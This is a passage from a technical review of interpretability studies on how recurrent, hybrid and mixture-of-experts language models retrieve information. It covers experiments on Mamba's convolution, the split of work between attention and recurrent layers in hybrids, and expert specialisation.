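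Decay can't easily fix this. A low α shrinks everything already in the state, so it can't erase one option while keeping an earlier one. Neighbouring tokens also decay by almost the same amount. The layer could still separate the summaries perfectly if their keys were at right angles, but four short answers to the same question are likely to have similar keys.

If each head's output is blurred, a model might combine several outputs to get a clear one. This would fit the earlier finding that the pruned recurrent models needed more aggregate heads than Llama did.

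Bick and colleagues also looked for this redundancy in the full models. They ranked heads on the dictionary task and switched off the top 30. Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell from 68.1% to 38.7%, but Llamba-8B's fell only from 60.7% to 58.1%. They conclude that Llamba spreads retrieval over many weak heads.

That is plausible, but the test can't establish it. They ranked the heads by removing them one at a time, which can miss redundant heads, perhaps including the ones that matter most in Llamba. The smaller Llamba-3B also didn't decline gradually. It lost ten points after the first ten removals and little more after that. The published ranking for Llama-3.1-8B contains neither of the two layer-17 heads described in the text as the strongest, so the comparison with Llama is hard to interpret.

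### Putting attention back

Bick and colleagues then tested whether recurrent layers fall short at the aggregate step. They trained 32 Mamba-2 layers separately, each to imitate one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and combined them without further training. The resulting model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%.

Next, they put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Most had little effect or lowered the score, but layer 17 raised it from 33% to 50%. Restoring only head 24 in that layer raised the score to 44%, and adding head 27 brought it to 50%, so these two heads account for the whole improvement.

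This is probably the paper's clearest evidence that poor aggregation limits the recurrent model. But two attention heads closed only half the gap, and the rest could come from poor gathering or from small errors that build up across the layers.

Mamba-2 layers can aggregate, despite this result. Llamba-8B has the same recurrent design as the assembled model and also learned from Llama, but its layers trained together as a complete model. It scores 60.7% on MMLU without any attention, so much of the assembled model's weakness came from how the researchers trained it.

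The same paper examines Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Bick and colleagues stopped nine selected attention heads from reading earlier tokens, but only at the final position. The MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge score stayed at about 70%. The heads could still gather information at earlier positions, so the MMLU drop came from losing the aggregate step.

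Aggregation in Zamba2 therefore depends heavily on attention. The experiment left the recurrent layers intact, so it can't show how much they contribute, for example by gathering information or by building the query that attention uses.

### Small models that seemed to work differently

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models from scratch on associative recall. In this task, the model reads key-value pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and must answer with the value "3" when it sees the key "C" again.

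The researchers corrupted the key, which made the models fail. Then they restored the vector entering the second layer at one position and checked whether the right answer came back:

- If restoring the value's position works, the first layer has already copied the key there. This is the first step of induction.
- If restoring the final position works, the first layer has already found the answer. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval.

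The table shows the probability of the right answer in the largest models, with 32 pairs in the prompt. Based is a design that alternates linear attention with short convolutions, which mix each token with the few before it. DeltaNet is Gated DeltaNet without the decay.

| Model | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
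| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

The transformer uses both layers to retrieve the value that follows a key, while Mamba retrieves it in one. A one-layer transformer can't do this because the value's position doesn't yet contain any information about the key. Attention from a later "C" would match the earlier "C" instead of the "3" that follows it.

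Mamba avoids this problem because each layer moves information between tokens twice, first in its short convolution and then in its recurrent state. Restoring whole layers can't show whether the convolution and the recurrent state carry out the two steps of induction within a single layer.

Arora and colleagues also tested this by removing Mamba's convolution or narrowing it to one token. Mamba failed the task in both cases, but a width of two tokens was enough. They then restored the output of the first layer's convolution at individual positions. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task reasonably well, the information about the key had moved to the next key, one position after the value. They concluded that Mamba does perform induction, using its convolution to join the pair and its state to look up the answer.

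### A recall circuit inside one layer

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how such a circuit could operate. They removed most of Mamba's other parts and kept a convolution covering two tokens, followed by a recurrent state. If xₜ is the vector for token t, the essential computation is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ xₜ₋₁ᵀ

oₜ = Sₜ xₜ = Σₛ xₛ (xₛ₋₁ · xₜ)

The convolution gives the layer access to the preceding token, so the layer can store each token under the one before it. In "C 3 F 9 C", the layer stores 3 under C and later 9 under F. It also stores F under 3, but this doesn't affect the result. The final C matches the stored key C, so the layer returns 3.

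The sum on the right performs induction by returning earlier tokens whose predecessors match the current token. A transformer's induction head makes the same comparison, but an earlier attention head has to supply each token's predecessor.

Koren and colleagues found that the weights of a trained linear model followed this structure almost exactly. They also converted the model's state back into a table of tokens and read the stored pairs from it. The stripped-down model had nearly perfect recall with the convolution and failed completely without it.

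Real models have far more tokens in their vocabulary than dimensions in their vectors, so the collisions described earlier add a little noise to every answer. Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, which stores items compactly under computed addresses, and estimate the chance of correct recall as

p ≈ Φ(√(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

where D is the length of the token vectors, N is the size of the state per channel, F is the number of pairs, V is the size of the vocabulary and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D = 64, N = 16 and V = 1,024, the formula gives about 97% for 16 pairs, 81% for 32 and 44% for 64. Recall gets steadily worse as the prompt adds pairs, even though the algorithm stays the same.

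The derivation covers only the simplified linear model. Full Mamba models followed a similar curve, but Koren and colleagues had to adjust one constant to fit it. They also reported the best of several training runs, so the formula describes what a state can hold rather than what a typical training run will achieve.

### The same trick in pretrained models

These were small models trained on artificial data, but the convolution does a similar job in Mamba models trained on ordinary text. *Towards Universality* traced induction through Mamba-130M. To predict B after the sequence A B … A, the model relied mainly on the recurrent state in layer 17 of 24. The convolution in that layer combined A and B, and the result entered the state one token after B.

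Wang and colleagues call this delay "off by one", and it matches what Arora and colleagues saw in their small models. Koren and colleagues' circuit stores the pair at B. It has to if the convolution covers only two tokens, because A is out of range from the position after B. A wider convolution allows the pair to be stored at either position, and it isn't clear why Mamba stores it at the later one.

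Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found the same shift in an early study of Mamba-370m, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. They used a version of the IOI task with three names. In one prompt, friends called Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office. Lauren and Isaac then give away a necklace, and the prompt ends just before the recipient's name, which should be "Lucas". The model completes about 96% of such prompts correctly.

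To find where information moves between tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso fed corrupted inputs to every layer's convolution, which also corrupted the input to the state. They then restored layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They always chose layer 39 of 48 first. Every final set also included layer 15, while layer 0 was usually unnecessary.

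In layer 39, the convolution moves each name one position forward before the state stores it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the layer's activity for each name over many prompts. Subtracting the average for one name and adding the average for another made the model prefer the new name as its answer more than 95% of the time.

But part of the task must happen before layer 39. The averages were interchangeable among the first three names in the prompt, but much less so between those and the two repeated names. Layer 39's convolution reaches only two tokens back, which isn't far enough to determine which sentence a name is in, so something earlier must have marked the repetitions. The study doesn't identify what did. GPT-2 small also has to detect the repeated name before its name-mover heads can copy the other one. The two models may therefore share this order of steps, but the evidence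 isn't detailed enough to show that they use the same circuit.

### Does Mamba need the convolution?

In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) found that a one-layer Mamba recalled 98% of the values without the convolution and 99% with it. They had searched much more finely for a good learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model. Mamba learned the task only within a narrow range of rates, so a coarser search could easily miss that range and make the architecture look incapable.

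A one-layer transformer scored 2%, but adding a convolution raised this to 99%. Applying the convolution to only the keys or only the values was enough. This is consistent with the idea that attention can do the lookup but needs something else to join neighbouring tokens first.

Okpekpe and Orvieto didn't trace how Mamba joins the pairs without a convolution. The recurrent state also carries information from one token to the next, so it might both join the pairs and store them. Okpekpe and Orvieto's results conflict with those of Arora and colleagues, who also tried a range of learning rates and still saw Mamba fail without the convolution. But Okpekpe and Orvieto asked about several keys in each training sequence, while Arora and colleagues asked about only one, which gives the model less to learn from.

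In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) compared very small models whose states each held 1,024 numbers. Each model had to recall values from 32 pairs. At the same learning rate, adding a convolution raised Gated DeltaNet's accuracy from 0.518 to 0.983 and a Mamba-2-style layer's from 0.151 to 0.592.

With a tuned learning rate, Gated DeltaNet reached 0.870 without the convolution, so most of its earlier deficit came from poor training. The Mamba-2-style layer still never got above 0.172 without it. How much the convolution matters therefore seems to depend on the type of recurrent layer. Boesch and Wee didn't test the original Mamba, so their results don't settle the disagreement about it. They also note that their version of Mamba-2 trains less well than the official one.

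Boesch and Wee also found that a model can fail to retrieve even when its state has plenty of room. A model that could recall 32 pairs dropped to chance when it had to recall one of only four pairs after a stretch of irrelevant tokens. They then trained the same architecture while gradually lengthening that stretch. Seven of ten training runs learned the task, and accuracy in the successful case rose from 0.021 to 1.000. Without the gradual increase, only one run in ten succeeded. So a failed retrieval test alone doesn't show that the architecture is unable to do the task.

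### Where the previous-token step sits

In all the models that researchers have traced in enough detail, retrieval involves joining related tokens and then looking up the result, but which component joins the tokens varies between models.

| Model and task | What joins the tokens | What looks up the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, key-value pairs | attention in the first layer | attention in the second layer |
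| Small Mamba, key-value pairs | usually the convolution in the first layer | the state in the same layer |
| Mamba-130M, repeated sequence | the convolution in layer 17 | the state in layer 17 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B, multiple choice | gather channels in layer 35 | aggregate channels in layer 36 |

Falcon-Mamba is an exception, since it has convolutions but still uses two layers. Bick and colleagues say Arora and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they studied shallow models on synthetic tasks, which may reveal mechanisms that don't carry over to large language models.

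The distance between the tokens may explain this more specifically. A convolution covering four tokens can combine "C" and "3". But if every word and punctuation mark in "B. Access Point" is one token, the convolution at the line break reaches back only to the full stop. The "B" is outside its range, so a component with a longer memory has to carry the letter forward.

Arora and colleagues tested something close to this with a task in which related tokens form a tree and may be several positions apart. When they removed Mamba's convolutions, it still learned the task well, and the largest model scored 93.4%. Mamba now used two layers, the first of which copied the key to the value's position, much as in a transformer. They suggest that this could explain the mechanism Bick and colleagues found. The result also shows that even a shallow Mamba trained on synthetic data can learn two-layer retrieval.

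But distance can't be the whole explanation, because Mamba, with its convolutions in place, mostly solved the tree task within a single layer even though the related tokens weren't always neighbours. Large models may use two layers because natural text is more varied, because they have more layers available, or for some other reason. Repeating Arora and colleagues' convolution test on Falcon-Mamba with options of different lengths would show whether the convolution takes over the gathering when the options are short enough.

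## How hybrid models divide retrieval between attention and recurrent layers

Purely recurrent models such as Mamba have to retrieve information from their compressed state, but hybrid models can also use attention. A hybrid could learn to use both for retrieval, or only attention. The evidence so far suggests that the attention layers do nearly all the retrieval, while the recurrent layers help determine what the attention layers search for.

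### Removing attention

Michalak and Abreu tested RecurrentGemma at 2 and 9 billion parameters and Jamba-Mini-1.6 at 51 billion. They hid one sentence, about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, in a collection of essays and asked each model for the best thing to do in San Francisco. They used 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, placed the sentence at different points in the text, and gave partial credit for partly correct answers.

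They then switched off attention heads by setting their outputs to zero. To choose which heads to keep, they measured how focused each one was:

H = −Σₜ aₜ log₂ aₜ

where aₜ is the head's attention weight on token t. A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy H of 0, and a head that spreads its weight evenly over 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 10. They kept the heads with the lowest entropy.

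All three models scored 0% with no attention heads left. Repeating the context and the question, which helps purely recurrent models, made no difference. Jamba still retrieved the sentence almost perfectly with about 15% of its heads. Keeping only those heads lowered its MMLU score by six points, while removing all of them lowered it by about 42. Michalak and Abreu conclude from these results that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

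The 15% figure is approximate. Michalak and Abreu say in one place that Jamba collapses at six heads per layer and in another that it collapses at four, although they treat five as nearly perfect. RecurrentGemma-9B lost accuracy gradually as they removed heads, so it had no clear minimum number of heads. Entropy may also be a poor guide to which heads matter, because Jamba did slightly better on simple language tests with no attention than with 15% of its heads.

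A bigger problem is that the experiments never removed a recurrent layer, so they couldn't show whether attention is enough for retrieval on its own. One result suggests that the recurrent layers help. When all attention in RecurrentGemma-2B was disabled while the model read the prompt and restored while it wrote its answer, accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 50.3% for the intact model. Attention could apparently search a text that only the other layers had processed.

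### One dictionary question

Zeng and colleagues studied what recurrent layers do in a hybrid model when attention retrieves something. In each prompt, they gave a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", asked for the value of mango, and supplied the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", so the next word should be "wood". The four Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H models in the main study answered at least 99% of these prompts correctly.

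Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, arranged in a repeating pattern of three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one softmax attention layer. Zeng and colleagues call each group of three recurrent layers a block. To find where retrieval happens, they cut the model off after each layer in turn and checked which of the eight values had the highest logit. Accuracy stayed at chance until they included layer 19, an attention layer they call the reader, which raised accuracy two-thirds of the way from chance to the full model's score. Scores on general-knowledge tests rose gradually as they included more layers.

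The model answers the question in three steps:

1. Encode. The first recurrent block, in layers 0 to 2, processes the tokens so that later layers can tell "mango" from "cherry".
2. Address. The recurrent block in layers 16 to 18 carries "mango" from the question to the final token and writes a vector there that specifies which entry to look up.
3. Read. Attention in layer 19 turns this vector into a query, matches it to the entry for mango and copies "wood".

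The Address block mainly builds the reader's query rather than changing the keys in the dictionary. Zeng and colleagues tested this by running the model with and without the block, then combining the query from one run with the keys from the other. The reader gave the right entry the most attention on only about half the prompts when the query came from the run without the block, but on every prompt when the keys came from that run instead.

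They also found that the Address block's own recurrent state carries the key that the question asks about. When they replaced this state, just before the final token, with the same block's state from a prompt about a different key, the model gave that other key's value 99% of the time. Replacing the states of two earlier blocks had no effect, and neither did replacing the vector that enters the Address block at the final token.

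This is much easier than storing the whole dictionary. In these prompts, the key appears only a few tokens before the answer, so the state has to hold only one recent word, and collisions with other items hardly matter. It is unclear whether the same block would build the query if the question named the key hundreds of tokens before the answer.

The Encode block's role is less specific to retrieval. Removing the block reduced accuracy to 1%, but setting only its recurrent outputs to zero also raised perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text from 10.6 to 1,059. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the block with a fixed linear map that treats every token separately, accuracy returned to 100% and perplexity fell to 44.7. This map can't move information between tokens, so retrieval doesn't seem to need the block's recurrence. Later layers may only need the block's output in a form they can use, which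 could also explain the critical KV head in layer 0 of Qwen2.5. The sharp drop in accuracy after removing the first recurrent layer is therefore weak evidence that recurrent layers take part in retrieval, and the Address block provides much better evidence.

### Why removal and transplant disagree

Setting the Address block's recurrent outputs to zero in Qwen3.5-9B left accuracy at 100%. Zeng and colleagues transplanted the block's output at the final token from a prompt about one key into a prompt that had the same dictionary but asked about a different key. The model gave the first key's value in 99% of cases.

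| Block in Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention on the right entry after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode (layers 0–2) | 1% | 0.06 | 0% |
| Address (layers 16–18) | 100% | 0.06 | 99% |

In the intact model, the reader puts 0.83 of its attention on the right entry. Removing the Address block stops layer 19 from retrieving that entry, but attention layers 23 and 27 still retrieve it, because later recurrent blocks carry a weaker signal about which key is in the question. In a transplant, the Address block supplies a strong signal for the wrong key, which overrides the weaker signal and makes all three attention layers retrieve the wrong entry. So the block normally controls the answer, even though the model can retrieve the right entry without it. The backup pair in the earlier toy example works similarly, with head B taking over when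 head A is inactive.

Accuracy also understates the damage. Removing the Address block cut the average logit gap between the right value and an alternative from 23.8 to 11.6, but a gap of 11.6 still makes the right value about 100,000 (e¹¹·⁶) times as likely as the alternative. The model can therefore lose about half of the original gap without making a mistake.

The effect of removing the Address block also depends on the model. Removal reduced accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to 0% in Granite-4.0-1B. A researcher using ablation alone would have found the block in these small models and missed it in the 9B model. Results also depend on whether the test targets a single layer or the whole block. Transplanting any single layer of the block had no effect on the answers of either Qwen model, but transplanting one layer in Granite-4.0-1B redirected 93% of that model's answers.

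These results weaken claims based only on ablation. If removing a component destroys a behaviour, the component may, like the Encode block, be doing general work that a simple linear map could replace. A component may also determine the answer in the intact model even if removing it changes nothing. Researchers therefore need both removal and transplant tests, and they should measure logits and attention as well as accuracy.

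### Moving a block between models

Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H come from different developers and use different recurrent layers, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 respectively. Zeng and colleagues tested whether one model's Address block could work in place of the other's. The two models represent information differently, so the researchers fitted linear maps to translate between the models' vectors. They then replaced one model's block with the other's without changing any of the original weights.

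A fitted map might learn the block's function by itself, so the researchers also replaced the block with a linear map alone. In another control, they inserted the new block with its recurrent outputs set to zero, leaving only its feed-forward layers active.

| New block from | Inserted into | No block | Linear map alone | New block without recurrence | New block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite-4.0-1B | 1% | 24% | 28% | 92% |
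| Granite-4.0-1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.0-7B | 0% | 14% | 18% | 94% |
| Granite-4.0-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 30% | 21% | 46% |

In three of the four directions, the new block restored accuracy to 92–95%, while no control exceeded 30%. This makes sense because linear maps and feed-forward layers process each token separately, so they can't move "mango" to the final token.

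The Address blocks from Granite-4.0-7B worked much less well in Qwen3.5-9B, reaching only 46% accuracy, compared with 75% for the intact model. Zeng and colleagues cut Qwen off after layer 19 for this test so that later layers couldn't compensate. The low accuracy may be because Granite normally spreads the work over two Address blocks with an attention layer between them, and the researchers inserted both blocks without that layer.

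These transfers support the task view, since two separately trained models with different designs learned a step that one can perform for the other. But the step is simple, and both models are hybrids. Zeng and colleagues didn't try inserting an attention layer from an ordinary transformer. If that also worked, building the query would look like a general part of retrieval that recurrent layers happen to perform in these hybrids.

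### Larger models

Zeng and colleagues repeated the removal and transplant tests on six Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. The table gives averages over three prompt wordings, which is why the 9B model's accuracy after removal is 92% here.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 of 6 | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 of 6 | 41% | 100% |
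| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 of 8 | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 of 8 | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 of 16 | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 of 10 | 34% | 75% |

In the four smaller models, one Address block guides three attention layers, partly because the first of these layers influences the later ones. In the two largest models, different blocks guide different attention layers, so Zeng and colleagues could redirect the answer only by transplanting several blocks together.

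All six models have three recurrent layers for every attention layer, so that ratio alone doesn't determine how many blocks take part in retrieval. Size may explain the spread, but the two largest models also differ in architecture. The 27B model has 64 layers and uses all its parameters on every token, while the 35B model is a mixture of experts with 40 layers and uses about 3 billion parameters per token. Transplanting five blocks is also an easier test to pass than transplanting one, because it replaces much more of the model's activity. The 27B model still answered every question after losing all five blocks, so something outside those blocks can also supply the query.

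### Two-step questions in other hybrids

*The Key Handoff* examines questions that need two lookups. Suppose a story says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. To answer "Where is the ball?", a model has to find Alice's name, which isn't in the question, and then use it to find her location.

To see what the model carries from one step to the next, the researchers copied the vector at the final token from one story into another. In the first story, Alice is in the office, and this fact is on line 14 of a list. In the second, Alice is in the garden and line 14 puts Bob in the kitchen. The answer that becomes more likely shows what the vector contained:

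- "Office" means that it already contained the answer.
- "Garden" means that it contained Alice's name, which later layers looked up in the second story.
- "Kitchen" means that it contained the line number.

In Nemotron-H-8B, the effect of the name grew until layer 40, the last of four attention layers, and disappeared once the vector had passed through it. After that, "office" had an effect instead, so layer 40 had turned the name into an answer. Only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens are attention layers, but they accounted for 95% of the rise in the finished answer. Eight heads in layer 40 reproduced almost the whole effect, while eight heads in Granite-H reproduced about 70% of it.

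The vector also carried some information about the line number. When the name and the line number pointed to different places, Nemotron-H ranked the name's place first among seven candidates in only 39% of its answers, against 14% by chance. Hybrids may, like transformers, rely partly on position. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) gives Qwen3.5-4B a score of 0.72 for positional retrieval, within the range of transformers with the usual rotary position encoding. RecurrentGemma-2B and Granite-4.0-H-1B scored about 0.6, at the bottom of that range.

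*The Key Handoff* next tested whether recurrent layers carry the name to attention. In a run about Alice, selected recurrent outputs were replaced with those from a run about Bob. The model became less likely to look up Alice and more likely to look up Bob. Replacing other recurrent outputs barely affected the lookup of Alice, but in Nemotron-H it increased the lookup of Bob almost as much as replacing the selected ones did. The selected layers therefore seem necessary for finding Alice, but other layers can also carry a name.

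A further experiment tested whether recurrent layers also retrieve information. The hybrids in this study have two to eight recurrent layers after their last attention layer. The researchers changed only the memory of these late layers, so that it placed Alice in the kitchen and Bob in the garden. In Nemotron-H-8B, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" by an average of 2.7, and the odds rose in all 200 stories. Swapping two places that the question didn't ask about changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. The late layers evidently retrieved Alice's location from their own memory.

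This second route is weak. Altering the memory usually didn't change the model's top answer, because attention had already given "garden" a large lead. When the researchers left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the share of stories in which the altered memory changed the top answer from "garden" to "kitchen" rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H-8B, and by 1.4 to 11 points in three other hybrids that showed the effect.

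Three of the seven hybrids showed no such lookup, and architecture doesn't fully explain which ones. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 used the lookup, but the 12B model that Nvidia pruned and distilled to make it did not. The type of information also matters, since Nemotron-H-8B looked up places this way but not numbers.

### How much of retrieval is exclusive to attention?

Afendulev and colleagues provide the best support for a strict division. They let a hybrid read a context, deleted either its KV cache or its recurrent state, and then asked a question. They tested nine hybrids, including Qwen3.5, Falcon-H1 and the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear. None could retrieve a value from a small dictionary with only the recurrent state, but with only the KV cache they answered 64% to 99% of the questions correctly.

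This result is compatible with those of Zeng and colleagues, and it doesn't show that retrieval can work without recurrent layers. The models still processed the question normally, so an Address block could build a new state from it. The Encode block had already processed the dictionary, and the KV cache kept the results. Retrieval apparently needs recurrent layers to process the question, but not to retain the dictionary.

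The results also fit the weak lookup described in *The Key Handoff*, which usually changes the probabilities of possible answers without changing the answer the model gives. Afendulev and colleagues counted only exact answers, so their test could easily miss this effect.

Michalak and Abreu's claim therefore holds for only part of retrieval. In the hybrids studied so far, attention does the exact lookup that normally determines the answer. Recurrent layers help specify what to look up, and in some models they also do a little of the lookup. Two of Michalak and Abreu's three models were also unlikely to show recurrent lookup. These were RecurrentGemma models, which update each entry of their state separately and so, unlike Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, don't store pairs that a query could search by key.

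The fact that recurrent layers do so little lookup in hybrids, although they learn it in Mamba models, fits the cheapest-component argument.

### Functions other than retrieval

Afendulev and colleagues found the opposite pattern for instructions about how to respond. They told Qwen3.5-4B to answer only in a particular language, then asked a question in a different one. The model used the requested language 70% of the time when it had only the recurrent state from the instruction, and 1% of the time when it had only the KV cache. For Kimi Linear, the rates were 77% and 0%. In most of the models, the recurrent state was also better at maintaining a persona, such as a pirate or a detective.

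Both the KV cache and the recurrent state contained information about the requested language. With only the KV cache, Qwen3.5-9B could usually name that language when asked, but it gave the name in English instead of following the instruction to use it.

Deleting one kind of memory could disrupt a model, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. Each context had its own dictionary and language instruction. Qwen3.5-4B always gave the value from the dictionary in the context that supplied the KV cache, in the language requested by the context that supplied the recurrent state. This is stronger evidence than deletion because each memory came from the normal reading of a complete context.

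The division was less clear in larger Falcon-H1 models, which run attention and Mamba-2 side by side in every layer. The share of answers with both the expected value and the expected language fell from about 99% in the 3B model to 88% in the 7B model and 72% in the 34B model. In the 34B model, the KV cache alone preserved the persona better than the recurrent state did. Qwen3.5-27B still gave both the expected value and the expected language about 95% of the time, so size alone doesn't explain the change.

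The recurrent state also seems to hold the general meaning of a text without recording its exact words. Afendulev and colleagues showed models a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and asked whether it contained "sleep". With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly said yes for 87% of such lists, but for only 10% of lists of unrelated words. With only the KV cache, it never made this mistake.

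When a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, such as several countries with their capitals, some heads produce an output that represents the task. Adding the average output of these heads to the model's activations can make it perform the task on a prompt without examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) searched for these heads in two small hybrids, Hymba and Zamba2. Most of the effective heads were attention heads, and using the Mamba heads' outputs helped only slightly. But the method also had little effect on a pure Mamba-2 model, even though that model can learn from examples, so the method may miss what the Mamba-2 layers in Zamba2 contribute.

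Recurrent layers may also be better than attention layers at tracking something that changes. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that, among small models trained on sequences of code updates, a recurrent model and a hybrid predicted the final state almost perfectly, while a transformer got worse as the sequences grew longer.

Removing a hybrid model's recurrent part damages ordinary text prediction more than removing its attention does. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed each part from two small hybrids and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

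| Model | Intact | Without attention | Without recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 625 | 268,337 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 17.7 | 295 |

The Qwen comparison is unfair because removing recurrence takes out 18 layers, while removing attention takes out only 6, and each layer's feed-forward part is removed with it. When Borobia and colleagues removed 18 layers at random, perplexity rose even further, to an average of about 1.7 million. The Falcon comparison is fairer, since every layer contains both attention and recurrence and the researchers left the feed-forward part in place. Even in Falcon, the results measure only the immediate effect of losing a component, and removing either one reduced scores on knowledge and science questions to about chance.

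Attention layers may also have a special role in processing different languages. Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, measured how similarly models represent a sentence and its translation at each layer. In ordinary transformers, the similarity rises smoothly towards the middle layers and then falls. In four hybrids, including Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H, it changed abruptly around attention layers, most sharply at the first one. Models that mix full attention with sliding-window attention did not show these abrupt changes.

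This measurement led Bandarkar and colleagues to test whether the position of the attention layers matters, though it doesn't show what those layers do. They converted Qwen3-4B into five hybrids, each with full attention in a quarter of its layers, and trained them to imitate the original on text in 26 languages. One used the standard order, with three recurrent layers before each attention layer, and the other four began with an attention layer. Each of those four matched the standard-order hybrid's final result with at most about 40% of the training text. The biggest gains were mainly in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Telugu and Burmese, whose words tokenizers often split into many pieces. An early attention layer may help rejoin those pieces, although the researchers didn't test this directly.

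## Does each expert in a mixture-of-experts model hold one function?

The experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model all have the same design, so any division of functions between them has to emerge during training, whereas the attention and recurrent layers in a hybrid model have different abilities from the start. If each expert held one function, MoE models would be unusually easy to study, because the list of active experts would show what the model was doing.

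Researchers have given four main accounts of what an expert does:

| Account | What one expert might handle |
|---|---|
| Subject specialist | biology, whatever the sentence structure |
| Token-type processor | commas or numbers, whatever the subject |
| Task specialist | closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language |
| Bundle of unrelated features | instructions in C code, and also herbs and spices |

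An ordinary router could send an expert tokens about one subject or about several unrelated ones. It gives expert i the score wᵢ · x, where x is the token's vector and wᵢ is a learned direction. If wᵢ is the direction for herbs, only tokens about herbs score highly. If wᵢ is instead the sum of the direction for herbs and the direction for C code, and those two are at right angles, tokens of both kinds score highly and may go to the same expert. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of the model's vectors, which needn't match human categories unless training explicitly encourages it.

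### Subjects and token types

The developers of Mixtral reported that they saw no obvious link between experts and topics. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, repeated the test on GPT-OSS-20B with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including GitHub and PubMed. For each expert and source, they calculated

preference = source's share of the expert's tokens ÷ source's share of all tokens

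An expert dedicated to code would score far above 1 for GitHub and close to 0 for most other sources. A few experts had strong peaks, but most scores were close to 1.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, go further, arguing that a "standing committee" of the same few experts handles most of the processing in every subject. They gave three MoE models exam questions from nine subject areas and found the experts with the highest average routing weights in each area. The overlap between areas (the number of experts in both lists divided by the number in either) averaged 0.87. In a model that runs eight experts per token, two subjects would typically share seven or eight of their top experts.

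However, Wang and colleagues normally recorded routing only at the last token of each question. The questions were all multiple choice, and such prompts often end the same way whatever the subject, so the overlap may come from the format.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that format does matter. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, they looked at single neurons in six MoE models. They scored each neuron on each type of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code:

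score = ‖w‖ × √(Σₜ (pₜ aₜ)²)

where aₜ is the neuron's activity on token t, pₜ is the routing weight of its expert and w is the vector that the neuron writes to the output. They then compared the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer.

Two samples of the same type of text had 58–74% of their top neurons in common, while different types had only 15–24%. Random sets would overlap by about 6%. When the subject stayed the same but the format changed from multiple choice to free text, the overlap averaged 35%, compared with more than 60% when both stayed the same. (These format figures are averages over several cut-offs, not only 6.25%.)

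Zhou and colleagues found that neurons in the top group for only one type of text were concentrated in some experts, though not confined to a dedicated one. Between 66% and 83% of these neurons were in experts where neurons for that type were over-represented, and those experts made up only 13–23% of the total. The router also sent these experts more text of the matching type. An expert can therefore favour mathematics while still processing a lot of other text, which would explain why some tests find subject specialists and others don't.

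The neuron scores include the routing weight, which accounts for some of this agreement between neurons and routing. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often the model used each expert, the typical correlation fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38.

The amount of specialisation also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how experts respond to Hebrew and English. In a Qwen model, 56% of experts had a measurable preference for one of the languages, but in a Nemotron model only about a quarter did.

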